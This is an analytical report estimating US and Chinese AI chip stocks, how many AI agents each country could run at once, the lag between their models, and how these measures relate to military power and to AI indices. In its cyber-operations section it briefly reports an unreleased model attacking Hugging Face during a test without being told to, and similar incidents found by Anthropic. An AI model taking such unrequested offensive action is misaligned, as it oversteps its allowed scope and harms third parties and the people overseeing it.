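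Real racks are slower. Epoch compared its model with 111 measured runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. After this correction, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second on short requests. Epoch then estimated what all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, could produce together if they ran only Kimi K2.6:

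| Input per request | Output of all 3.4 million chips | Output per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (ordinary questions) | 20 billion tokens a second | about 5,900 |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | about 1,800 |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent task) | 500 million | about 150 |

The last row is probably too low for real agents because Epoch treats every request as new. An agent on a long task usually resends the same text with a little added, so the chips can reuse their stored results.

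### The calculation

Agents running at once = chips available × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip × utilisation ÷ tokens per second that one agent needs

Utilisation is the average load on the inference chips as a share of what they could handle. It stays well below 100% because demand drops at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods. ChinaTalk's demand estimate used 55%, within a plausible range of 40 to 70%. Some sources also use "utilisation" for the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch's per-chip figures already include that share, so multiplying by it again would count the loss twice.

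The calculation for the United States at the end of 2025 assumes that 72% of the GB200 and GB300 chips were in the country, which is Epoch's figure for the American share of all AI compute. It also assumes that half of those chips ran models, as at OpenAI. Each agent needs 35 tokens a second, which Epoch treats as the slowest speed that users find acceptable.

Chips in the United States: 3.4 million × 72% ≈ 2.4 million
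Chips running models: 2.4 million × 50% = 1.2 million
Average output: 1.2 million × 1,800 × 55% ≈ 1.2 billion tokens a second
Agents at once: 1.2 billion / 35 ≈ 34 million

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| Requests of 8,000 tokens | 110 million |
| Requests of 128,000 tokens | 3 million |
| Utilisation of 40% or 70% | 25 or 43 million |
| Every chip runs models and none trains them | 68 million |
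| Chips run at half the modelled speed | 17 million |
| A model that costs as much to run as GPT-5.5 | 9 million |
| All other American AI chips included, at the same output per H100e | 85 million |

Request length matters most, changing the estimate almost fortyfold. The half-speed row reflects a test in which GB300 chips ran Kimi K3 at about half the speed that a newer Epoch model predicted. The GPT-5.5 row is based on prices. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot sells at close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to run. A country that uses its best model for everything can therefore run fewer agents than a rival with the same chips and a smaller model.

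The amount of work that agents do depends on their speed as well as their number, since an agent running at a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long. To compare agents with people, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours processes about 240,000 tokens. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so it would need 0.8 to 8 million to match an eight-hour working day. OpenAI was producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, which gave a median estimate of 7 million digital workers and a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can do.

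Comparisons between countries are more reliable than these totals. If both countries ran the same model on the same tasks, the tokens each agent needs would cancel out, and so would much of the effect of request length. The comparison would then depend on the number of chips, how busy they are and how well they suit inference. The last of these is the main problem with counting China's chips in H100e.

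### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after American rules limited the arithmetic speed of exported chips but not their memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware compares its specifications with those of the H100:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second | 296 trillion | 1,980 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |

By arithmetic, China's 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth they count as eight times as many:

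1,495,352 × 4.0 / 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million H100s

Before mass production began, SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. IFP, a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* give the H20 the same 20% advantage. These findings may not be independent, because the H20's memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100's is 3.35, so anyone working from the specifications would get about 20%. Tom's Hardware calls the H20 3.3 to 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work. That is true of training and prefill, which depend on arithmetic speed, while the 20% advantage applies to decoding. A company that owns both chips can do prefill on the H100 and decoding on the H20.

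Measuring by memory bandwidth also changes China's share of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB a second (range 68 to 75 million). The table uses ChinaTalk's chip counts. Its bandwidths for the Huawei chips and the A100 come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

| Chips in China | Number | H100e | TB a second per chip | Total, million TB a second |
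|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 3.35 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Total | 3.2 million | 1.14 million | | 9.9 |
| Share of the world | | 5.7% | | 14% |

The H20s alone make up about 1% of the world's compute measured by arithmetic speed and 8.5% measured by memory bandwidth. Smuggled chips would add about two percentage points by either measure, because their ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed is close to the world average. China therefore had about 16% of the world's AI chip bandwidth inside its borders, roughly twice its share of arithmetic speed. IFP proposed in 2025 that American export rules also limit memory bandwidth, because the existing limits let through a chip well suited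 to inference.

But bandwidth flatters China, because the newest American chips have other advantages. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once. *Agentic inference capacity* here means a model working with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request. The index takes account of memory size, the links between chips and the use of lower-precision arithmetic, but not of how good the software is. By this measure one GB300 equals eight H200s, the H100's successor, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. The H20 has less memory than the H200, so counting the two as equal is generous to China:

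1.5 million H20s / 8 ≈ 190,000 GB300s

That is an eighth of the GB300s sold by the end of 2025, before counting any other American chip. China's real share of inference capacity was therefore probably between the 6% and 14% in the table. Using the same assumptions as before, 6% would let China run about 7 million agents at once and 14% about 17 million, compared with 85 million for the United States.

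China's share has probably fallen since. In Epoch's index, the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73% of the capacity for this kind of work. China can get them only by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

Chinese chipmakers may narrow the gap. City News Service's *Iluvatar CoreX's New GPU Matches Nvidia H200 in Inference Tests* reports that Iluvatar's new Tiangai 300 chip produced 5% more output than the H200. Iluvatar ran the demonstration itself, and the report gives no production figures. By June 2025 the company had shipped only about 53,000 AI chips of all kinds. Even if it can make the Tiangai 300 in large numbers, one GB300 would count as about eight Tiangai 300s on Epoch's index.

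### Who uses the compute

Most of a country's chips are not running its best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers used in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
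| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more certain because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta have wide ranges because outsiders do not know how Google and Meta divide their chips among frontier models, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

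Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That conclusion depends on how quickly companies install the chips they buy. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e:

Share of all chips sold (20 million H100e): 31%
Share of chips in use, if installation takes one quarter (16 million): 38%
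Share of chips in use, if installation takes two quarters (12 million): 51%

The rest runs recommendation systems, image and video models, weaker language models and the open-weight models that many companies host themselves. A government could take over some of this capacity in an emergency, but it does not add to the number of frontier agents running today.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024. The inference half excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers. Epoch thinks including it would raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%.

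Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. The estimate fits the figures here if it counts only chips inside China, which ChinaTalk put at about 1.8 million H100e. But OpenAI can direct all of its compute to one purpose, while China's is spread over dozens of developers and many local data centres.

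### Evidence of shortages in China

Chinese labs say they are short of chips. The same Understanding AI article, written after visits to Moonshot and other companies, concludes that the shortage is holding Chinese AI back. Qian adds that the shortage leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Washington had tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and data centres elsewhere in Asia now had spare capacity.

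A shortage shows that demand exceeds supply, but it doesn't show how large the supply is. American companies were short of compute in 2026 too. Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours, and the price of renting AI chips by the hour rose about 30%. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold.

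Epoch's serving figures also help with a puzzle from the token counts. At the rate ChinaTalk assumed for business use, China's official total of 140 trillion tokens a day would need 7.3 million H100e, far more than any estimate of what China has. But if the total includes input tokens, as Google's published count very likely does, output is only a small part of it. With 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output:

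Output: 140 trillion / 26 ≈ 5.4 trillion tokens a day ≈ 62 million a second
H100e needed at full load: 62 million / 750 ≈ 83,000

The rate of 750 tokens a second per H100e comes from Epoch's figures for GB200 and GB300 chips. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the official count implies a stock of about 200,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 237,000 for running all of China's models. China would need more of its older chips than this suggests, but the implied stock is no longer impossible. The shortage that Chinese labs describe may therefore be partly due to who holds the chips. Moonshot, for example, cannot use chips that belong to ByteDance or sit in a local government's half-empty data centre.

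Software problems also keep some Chinese chips from doing useful work. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, unstable and poorly documented. Inference is easier than training, and ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

### Electricity

A data centre can run only as many chips as it can power:

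Compute in use = the smaller of chips installed and power available ÷ power per chip

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued on a podcast in 2026 that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, "because energy's free". ChinaTalk replied that China makes fewer AI chips than the United States as well as worse ones. The argument can be tested by asking what China would need to match OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 with Huawei chips. At Horinger, each H100e needs about 2.1 kilowatts (kW):

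Power: 1.74 million H100e × 2.1 kW ≈ 3.7 GW, or about 32 terawatt-hours a year
Chips: 1.74 million H100e / 0.59 H100e per chip ≈ 3 million

Running the chips would take about 0.3% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity China generates a year, but making them would take two years at Huawei's expected 2026 rate of output. This supports Qian's point that spare power does not make up for missing chips, although it does help with inefficient ones. Nvidia's B200 does about twice as much arithmetic per unit of energy as Huawei's 910C, according to Blablová and Rahman.

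Electricity is more likely to be the scarce input in the United States. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell about 23 million H100e in 2026. Running them all at Colossus 2's 0.85 kW per H100e would take about 20 GW, ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The American figure will be lower, since some of the chips go abroad and newer ones need less power per H100e. Huawei's 2026 output would need less than 2 GW. If American utilities and builders cannot connect new data centres fast enough, some of the country's chips will sit unused, and an estimate based on sales will overstate what it can run.

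### What changes in a war

A government at war would probably stop much of its AI training and use the chips for inference. If half the chips had been training models, switching all of them would double the number of agents. The switch can be quick because a trained model is a file that any data centre with suitable chips can copy, and ChinaTalk notes that Chinese training clusters already switch to inference between training runs. The American and Chinese governments can both legally take capacity from civilian users. The American president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put military orders ahead of others, and China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property.

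The smaller a country's total, the more civilian use it has to give up. Suppose each side wants 4 million agents for its armed forces and intelligence services:

United States: 4 million / 85 million ≈ 5% of capacity
China: 4 million / 17 million ≈ 24%, or 4 million / 7 million ≈ 57%

China could plausibly do this, but its companies and government offices would notice. It is less clear whether an armed force could use 4 million agents. People have to give the agents access to data and check what they produce, and the force may run out of staff who can do this before it runs out of chips.

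China would probably also lose the roughly 1 million H100e that it rents abroad. The tighter American rules of 2026 cut off some of this access in peacetime.

Strikes and sabotage are a greater danger to countries that concentrate their chips. At the end of 2025, one campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100e for Anthropic, some 40% of what the company used, and two sites in Memphis held about 90% of SpaceXAI's computing power. Losing a building may stop a large training run entirely, but it stops only the inference running there, because each copy of a model works independently. An attacker could also disable a data centre by destroying its substation. Missile strikes on the American mainland would be a huge escalation in a war over Taiwan, so sabotage and hacking are more likely threats there.

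Cutting undersea cables would disrupt AI agents that work with text less than those that work with images or video. A token is about four characters, so an agent writing 35 tokens a second sends about 1.1 kilobits a second. A million such agents send about 1.1 gigabits a second, which a few satellite links could carry. Images and video are far larger, so losing a cable would be a much bigger problem for an analyst in Guam who wanted a model in Virginia to search drone footage.

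Closer to the fighting, jamming can cut every link, and a drone or vehicle then has only the model it carries. Memory bandwidth is the limit there too. The Jetson Orin Nano, the drone module described earlier, can read about 68 gigabytes a second. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes:

68 / 4 = 17 tokens a second at most

That is half the speed assumed for one agent in a data centre, and the model is less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6. Such a module is enough for target recognition, but not for planning an attack or hacking an enemy network. For units that expect to lose their connection, an analyst should count the modules they carry, test the models that run on those modules, and leave the national total of data-centre chips out of the estimate.

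## Checking whether one measure predicts another

People usually quote a chip total or a drone count because they expect it to predict something else. They expect more chips to lead to better models, better models to a stronger army, and a larger force to a better chance of winning. If all three links held, an analyst could measure compute alone and infer the rest. Researchers have tested each link, and the evidence is best for the first.

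### From compute to models

IFP estimates that the leading American labs can use about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that, on past trends, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

The step from 16 to 13 months depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose a model's capability depends on its developer's effective compute, meaning chip time multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a follower with a sixteenth as much stands where the leader stood when it had a sixteenth of today's amount:

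Lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(G)
13 = 12 × log(16) / log(G), so G ≈ 13

IFP's two figures therefore imply that effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. This is plausible, because Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Since the scale is logarithmic, recovering half the months requires a saving in compute equal to the square root of the ratio:

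Lag after distillation: 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months
Compute saving that distillation must provide: √16 = 4 times

The result is close to the average lag of seven months on the ECI, but the ratio is in dispute. In August 2026 an IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), put the American advantage at about 10 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1.

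The growth rate is uncertain too. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an *existing* score on the Artificial Analysis index falls about sixtyfold a year, halving every two months. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would catch up with today's frontier in about eight months (four halvings), even if it got no new chips.

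| American advantage | Source of the ratio | Lag if G = 13 | Lag if G = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | IFP, as ChinaTalk reports | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10 to 1 | Fist and colleagues | 11 | 7 |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | 10 | 6 |
| 7 to 1 | Epoch AI's national shares | 9 | 6 |
| 2 to 1 | AI Futures Project, if China pools its chips | 3 | 2 |

The growth rate matters more than an exact chip count for predicting the lag. Replacing 16 with 9 shortens the lag by less than three months, while using the higher growth rate shortens it by about five. The higher rate also gives roughly the observed lag without a correction for distillation. That rate probably already reflects some distillation, because the models that set records for cheap training may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones.

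IFP's own figures are hard to reconcile. Fist and colleagues attribute an eight-month lead to the 10 to 1 advantage and expect another seven months if the United States stopped distillation. A ratio of 10 would therefore give a 15-month lead without distillation, compared with 13 months from a ratio of 16. The seven-month figure is an estimate from the American industry, which wants government help against distillation.

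### How labs with fewer chips keep up

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can invent better algorithms, copy the leader's ideas or train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that only training on the leader's outputs helps the lab with less compute much more than it helps the leader.

Invention probably favours the richer lab, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Copying can be fast. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too, and even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

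If copying saved much experimentation, followers would spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI found this pattern at the Chinese company MiniMax but not at Z.ai. It compared only three companies and called the evidence inconclusive.

Distillation has more support. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, against 71.5% for R1. Smaller models trained the same way gained less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. IFP's fourfold saving fits this guess, but both rely on the R1 experiments, so the agreement is weak evidence.

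The experiments also imply that a lab short of chips can gain only a limited amount from distilling, because it can train only small student models. Export controls and defences against distillation therefore overlap, so adding together the months that each is supposed to gain would overstate their combined effect.

According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had taken more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Khan told the newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he co-wrote the IFP report, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm it. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as American ones. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself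 as Claude. A model could learn to do this from web pages that contain Claude's answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

Asia Society disputes the link between compute and models, arguing that the model gap narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its export controls. The starting figure is close to the ECI's unrepresentative 14-month peak, and the end figure is well below most estimates from 2026. The controls also leaked, so tighter rules did not necessarily widen the compute gap, and Epoch guesses that the overall compute gap has hardly changed. If so, the theory predicts a roughly constant lag between models.

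In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, Lennart Heim limits the theory in a different way. He thinks export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one excellent model, but it can serve fewer people and run fewer experiments. By this reasoning, compute should predict a country's inference capacity better than it predicts how far its best model lags.

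### A test under way

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distil. Both now hide the models' full reasoning and look for customers who are harvesting outputs, and Anthropic says that early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. Even that may not be enough. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude:

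100 billion × 1% = 1 billion tokens
100 billion × 10% = 10 billion tokens

The effect will take time to show in the lag, which can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. If Chinese labs went on at half the American pace, adding IFP's 6.5 months would take 13 months, so the full effect would appear in late 2027. A nine-month lag, which Tom's Hardware raised as a possibility in November, would be an early sign at most.

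Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, so either change could explain a growing lag. Comparing mathematics with coding might separate the two causes. The labs can hide a model's reasoning about a mathematics problem, but ChinaTalk points out that a customer who uses Claude to write software still sees the code and each action Claude takes. If distillation matters as much as IFP believes, Chinese models should fall further behind in mathematics than in coding, whereas a shortage of chips should slow both.

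The theory would be seriously weakened if the compute ratio grew, the defences held, and the lag on private tests was still about six months at the end of 2027. Until then, an analyst can treat a change in compute as a sign that models will change perhaps six months to a year later, since installing chips takes a quarter or two and training takes several more months. Today's lag is a poor forecast if the supply of American help changes, so *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States.

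### From models to military use

American forces have reportedly used a frontier model in at least two operations. In January 2026 they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a month later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that they had used Claude in the raid through Palantir's software. Nobody has said publicly what Claude did, and the raid might have gone the same way without it. The evidence from Iran is more specific. Claude was part of the Maven system, which helped select more than 1,000 targets in a day. That figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were correct or how many the staff would have found with older software.

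At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. The Pentagon also named the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Segal notes that Claude was supporting operations in Iran when the Pentagon applied the label, and he thinks the aim was to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms.

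The country with the best model therefore cannot assume that its armed forces will have it. The United States had other strong suppliers, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the government, so the government didn't lose the national lead by losing one company. But it did risk losing time, because the six months allowed for replacing Claude were about as long as the American lead over China.

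Segal considers the stable relationship between China's ruling party and its technology firms a competitive advantage. Beijing sets the long-term strategy, and its policy of military-civil fusion moves civilian technology to the PLA. But the PLA does not need much co-operation from a developer that has already published its model. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

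There is little public evidence of how the PLA has used DeepSeek. In 2025 a hospital of its Central Theatre Command announced that it was using DeepSeek to help doctors plan treatment. The state arms maker Norinco also presented a support vehicle, the P60, that it said ran on DeepSeek. The hospital is a case of actual use, but not for combat, and the vehicle had only been announced. Most of the public evidence about the PLA and DeepSeek consists of procurement requests, which show demand rather than use.

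An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that military advantage comes from the lead in models, but that access to a good model is only a necessary condition. The record so far fits the second claim better. Integration took months even where the software and data feeds already existed, so a seven-month lead in models can disappear before a headquarters is using the newer model. If PLA command posts in 2027 exercises produced target lists as quickly and accurately as American ones, with models eight months older, that would be good evidence that the model lead does not matter for this work. If they fell behind mainly on tasks that older models cannot do, the link between the model lead and military performance would look much stronger.

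### Cyber operations

Hacking is where a lead in AI models seems most likely to turn directly into force. The model does much of the work itself, the target is already connected to a network, and nobody has to build or deliver a weapon. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. Anthropic then found three similar incidents in its own records. No armed force had fielded any of these models.

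But an attacker does not need to come from the leading country. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases. The American lead did not protect the targets, because the group was using an American model. Anthropic could watch the group and close its accounts, but the American government could not watch a hacker in this way if he ran an equally good open-weight model on his own computers.

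The lead also helps defenders, but only if they use the time it gives them. Fist and colleagues expected in August that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to find and repair weaknesses first.

It is much less certain that better hacking changes the course of a war. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on the Viasat network, which Ukraine's armed forces used, but the attack did not decide the battle for Kyiv. Hackers usually have to prepare their access long before they can disable a port or an air-defence network at a chosen hour, and a model that finds software flaws quickly shortens only part of that work.

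A model lead should therefore produce more successful intrusions within weeks or months. One way to check is to follow Google's yearly count of previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploit, which attributes some of the exploitation to governments. If Chinese state groups kept up with American ones in that count through 2027 while using clearly weaker models, the model lead would be a poor predictor even of hacking.

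### From numbers to results in war

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle tested whether the side with more resources wins wars. He found that the usual measures predicted the winner little better than chance. The side with more troops won only about half of the wars since 1900 that he examined, and the side with the larger economy won about six in ten.

Biddle's explanation is force employment, or how an army uses what it has. Since 1918 the firepower of modern weapons has destroyed troops who move in the open. Skilled attackers spread out, use cover, and advance while other units fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Skilled defenders hide, place their positions in depth and keep reserves. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks after a huge air bombardment. The outnumbered Germans had prepared a deep defence. They stopped the attack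 within a few miles and destroyed or disabled hundreds of tanks. In March 1918 the Germans had similar technology to the British and no great advantage in total numbers, but they broke through because the British had put too many men too far forward.

Technology matters in this theory mainly when one side makes mistakes. Biddle studied a computer reconstruction of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American crews had sights that could see through a sandstorm and won with almost no losses. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries, American losses rose sharply, even though neither side's equipment had changed. This suggests that a lead in military AI would help most against an army that fights badly, and we can't identify such an army by counting systems.

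Michael Beckley, another political scientist, argued in "The Power of Nations" (2018) that gross measures, such as total economic output or the size of the armed forces, ignore what a country must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. In the nineteenth century, for example, China had a larger economy than Britain but lost both Opium Wars. Beckley multiplies gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person as a rough measure of net resources, and found that this predicted the winners of wars and disputes since 1816 better than gross measures did.

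With round figures for 2025, the choice matters a great deal for the United States and China:

GDP alone: $30 trillion / $19 trillion ≈ 1.6 to 1
GDP × GDP per person: (30 × 89,000) / (19 × 13,500) ≈ 10 to 1
The same, adjusted for China's lower prices: (30 × 89,000) / (41 × 29,000) ≈ 2.2 to 1

The last two lines use the same theory but differ more than fourfold, so Beckley's index is less conclusive than its record suggests. It is still a useful correction to totals of chips and drones. For compute, the equivalent question is how much a country could spare for its armed forces after meeting civilian needs.

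Biddle and Beckley disagree about where military skill comes from. In earlier work Beckley found that richer countries fight better, man for man, which would let an analyst predict skill from income. Biddle treats skill as a choice that some rich armies fail to make. On either view, skill changes over years, far more slowly than model scores or drone output, so a new lead in equipment does little to predict the outcome of a war in the next few months.

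The war in Ukraine gives some support to each view. The number of drones now matters for casualties, since small attack drones cause most of them, but it is not a good predictor of ground gained. Both sides have flown millions of drones, yet Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Biddle argued in 2023 that the war looked much like earlier ones because troops had adapted by digging in and dispersing, although both armies now have many times more drones than they did then.

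Differences between units fit his theory better than national totals do. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has claimed that they make up about 2% of the armed forces and cause around a third of Russian losses. He has an interest in a high figure, and his units also receive more and better drones than others. In early 2025 Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, helped drive Ukraine out of the Kursk region by concentrating its attacks on supply vehicles and drone crews. Rubikon used its drones skilfully, but some of them were steered through fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop.

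AI could weaken Biddle's finding by replacing some of the skill soldiers need. If a recruit with a drone that guides itself to the target hits as often as a veteran pilot, the number of guided drones would predict results better than earlier counts of weapons did. Armies could test this by comparing hit rates for new and experienced crews, with and without guidance. Choosing the target, hiding the launch site and timing the attack would still take skill, so the comparison should also cover how many crews survive and whether the infantry behind them advances. If the side with more guided drones gained ground regardless of which units flew them, Biddle's theory would be wrong about this kind of war.

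## Putting the measures together for the United States and China

A country's strength in chips, models or drones only loosely predicts its strength in the other two, so an assessment of the United States and China has to use several measures. Analysts use them together in three ways. A composite index converts the measures to a common scale, weights them and adds them into one score per country. A table lists each measure separately, with a date and a level of confidence, and gives no total. A net assessment starts from a specific conflict and uses only the measures that affect what each side would have to do in it.

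### Building a composite index

Stanford publishes the formulas behind its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks countries by their AI activity. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, sorted 42 indicators for 36 countries into eight groups, or pillars, such as research, economy and infrastructure. The calculation has three steps:

Indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
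Pillar score = weighted average of the indicator scores
Index = weighted average of the pillar scores

Four senior members of the team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool used the median. For a later version, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the team consulted a panel of experts. Users can also set their own weights.

The first step, called normalising, can affect the result as much as the weights do. On private AI investment in 2025, the United States would score 100 and China about 4, because American investment was 23 times as large. Both would score 100 for having a national AI strategy. Averaging the two indicators gives China 52, so adding one yes-or-no indicator shrinks a 23-fold gap to less than twofold. Digital Planet's *The Emerging Geography of AI* instead scores countries by their distance from the average, so an average country gets 50 and one that is a standard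 deviation above it gets 65.

Several of Stanford's indicators measure China poorly. Both education indicators count degree courses taught in English. Five others use data from LinkedIn, which closed its last Chinese app in 2023. The tool replaces missing values with the median of all the countries, which would be a poor estimate for a country of China's size. The infrastructure pillar counts supercomputers on the Top500 list, which Chinese centres have largely stopped joining. It does not count AI chips, and none of the tool's 42 indicators is military.

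The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media founded and now publishes through the Observer newspaper, is broader. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) counts 122 indicators in the index's 2024 edition, grouped under implementation, innovation and investment. The categories it lists include supercomputers, patents and public trust in AI, but none of them is military. The index combines a country's total capacity (scale) with its capacity relative to its population or economy (intensity).

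Mixing measures of intensity and total scale can hide what matters in a contest between large powers. According to Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), South Korea has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and China has 166. Yet China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*, which appears to describe a newer edition of the Global AI Index with 108 indicators, puts Singapore third. Singapore's high intensity would not help it much in a war with a larger country.

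The consultancy BCG (2026) leaves out intensity because it considers competition in supplying AI largely a matter of scale. It compares countries on 19 variables in six groups: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. For most variables, it divides each country's value by the highest value, then averages the scores within each group. It includes no military variable and gives no overall total. BCG finds that the United States has kept its lead through talent and capital, while China has continued to close the gap in compute.

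The finding on compute probably depends on BCG's choice of variables. One is the capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. The other is access to advanced chips, which scores 1 for countries with no formal barriers and 0.75 or 0.5 for those under export controls:

China's data centres: 31 GW / 50 GW = 0.62
China's access to chips: 0.5 or 0.75
China's compute score: between 0.56 and 0.69

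BCG also cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China. On that measure China would score about 0.13.

### What the indices report

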